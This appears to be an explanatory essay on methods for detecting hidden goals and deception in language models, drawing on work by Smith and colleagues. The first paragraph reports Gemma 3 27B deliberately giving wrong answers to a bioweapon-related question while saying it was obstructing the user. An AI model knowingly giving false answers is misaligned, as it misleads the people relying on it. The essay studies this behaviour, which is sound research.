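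Behaviour that seems to reveal a hidden goal may also be an attempt to follow instructions. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the correct answer would help to create a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. The letters alone would suggest deception, but the full text suggests a compromise between refusing and answering in the required format.

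In conversation, a model's statements are also its only actions. An observer can compare what a person says with what they do, but can only compare a chat model's statements with each other. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that write software or use tools, because these models' actions can contradict their words. But behaviour in these settings also has more alternative explanations, including simple habits that training happened to reward.

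Examining a model's internals may not settle the question either. A chess program that searches through possible moves might regularly play a certain kind of attack without having any component that represents it, because each attack comes from a separate search. A model's goal could be a similar regularity in its behaviour. If so, failing to find the goal in the model's activations would not show that the model lacks it.

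Smith and colleagues say that a system has a belief or a goal to the extent that assuming it does helps predict what the system will do. They accept that several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which one the system has. Replaying a model from edited starting points can distinguish two combinations only if they predict different behaviour in some context the investigator can create.
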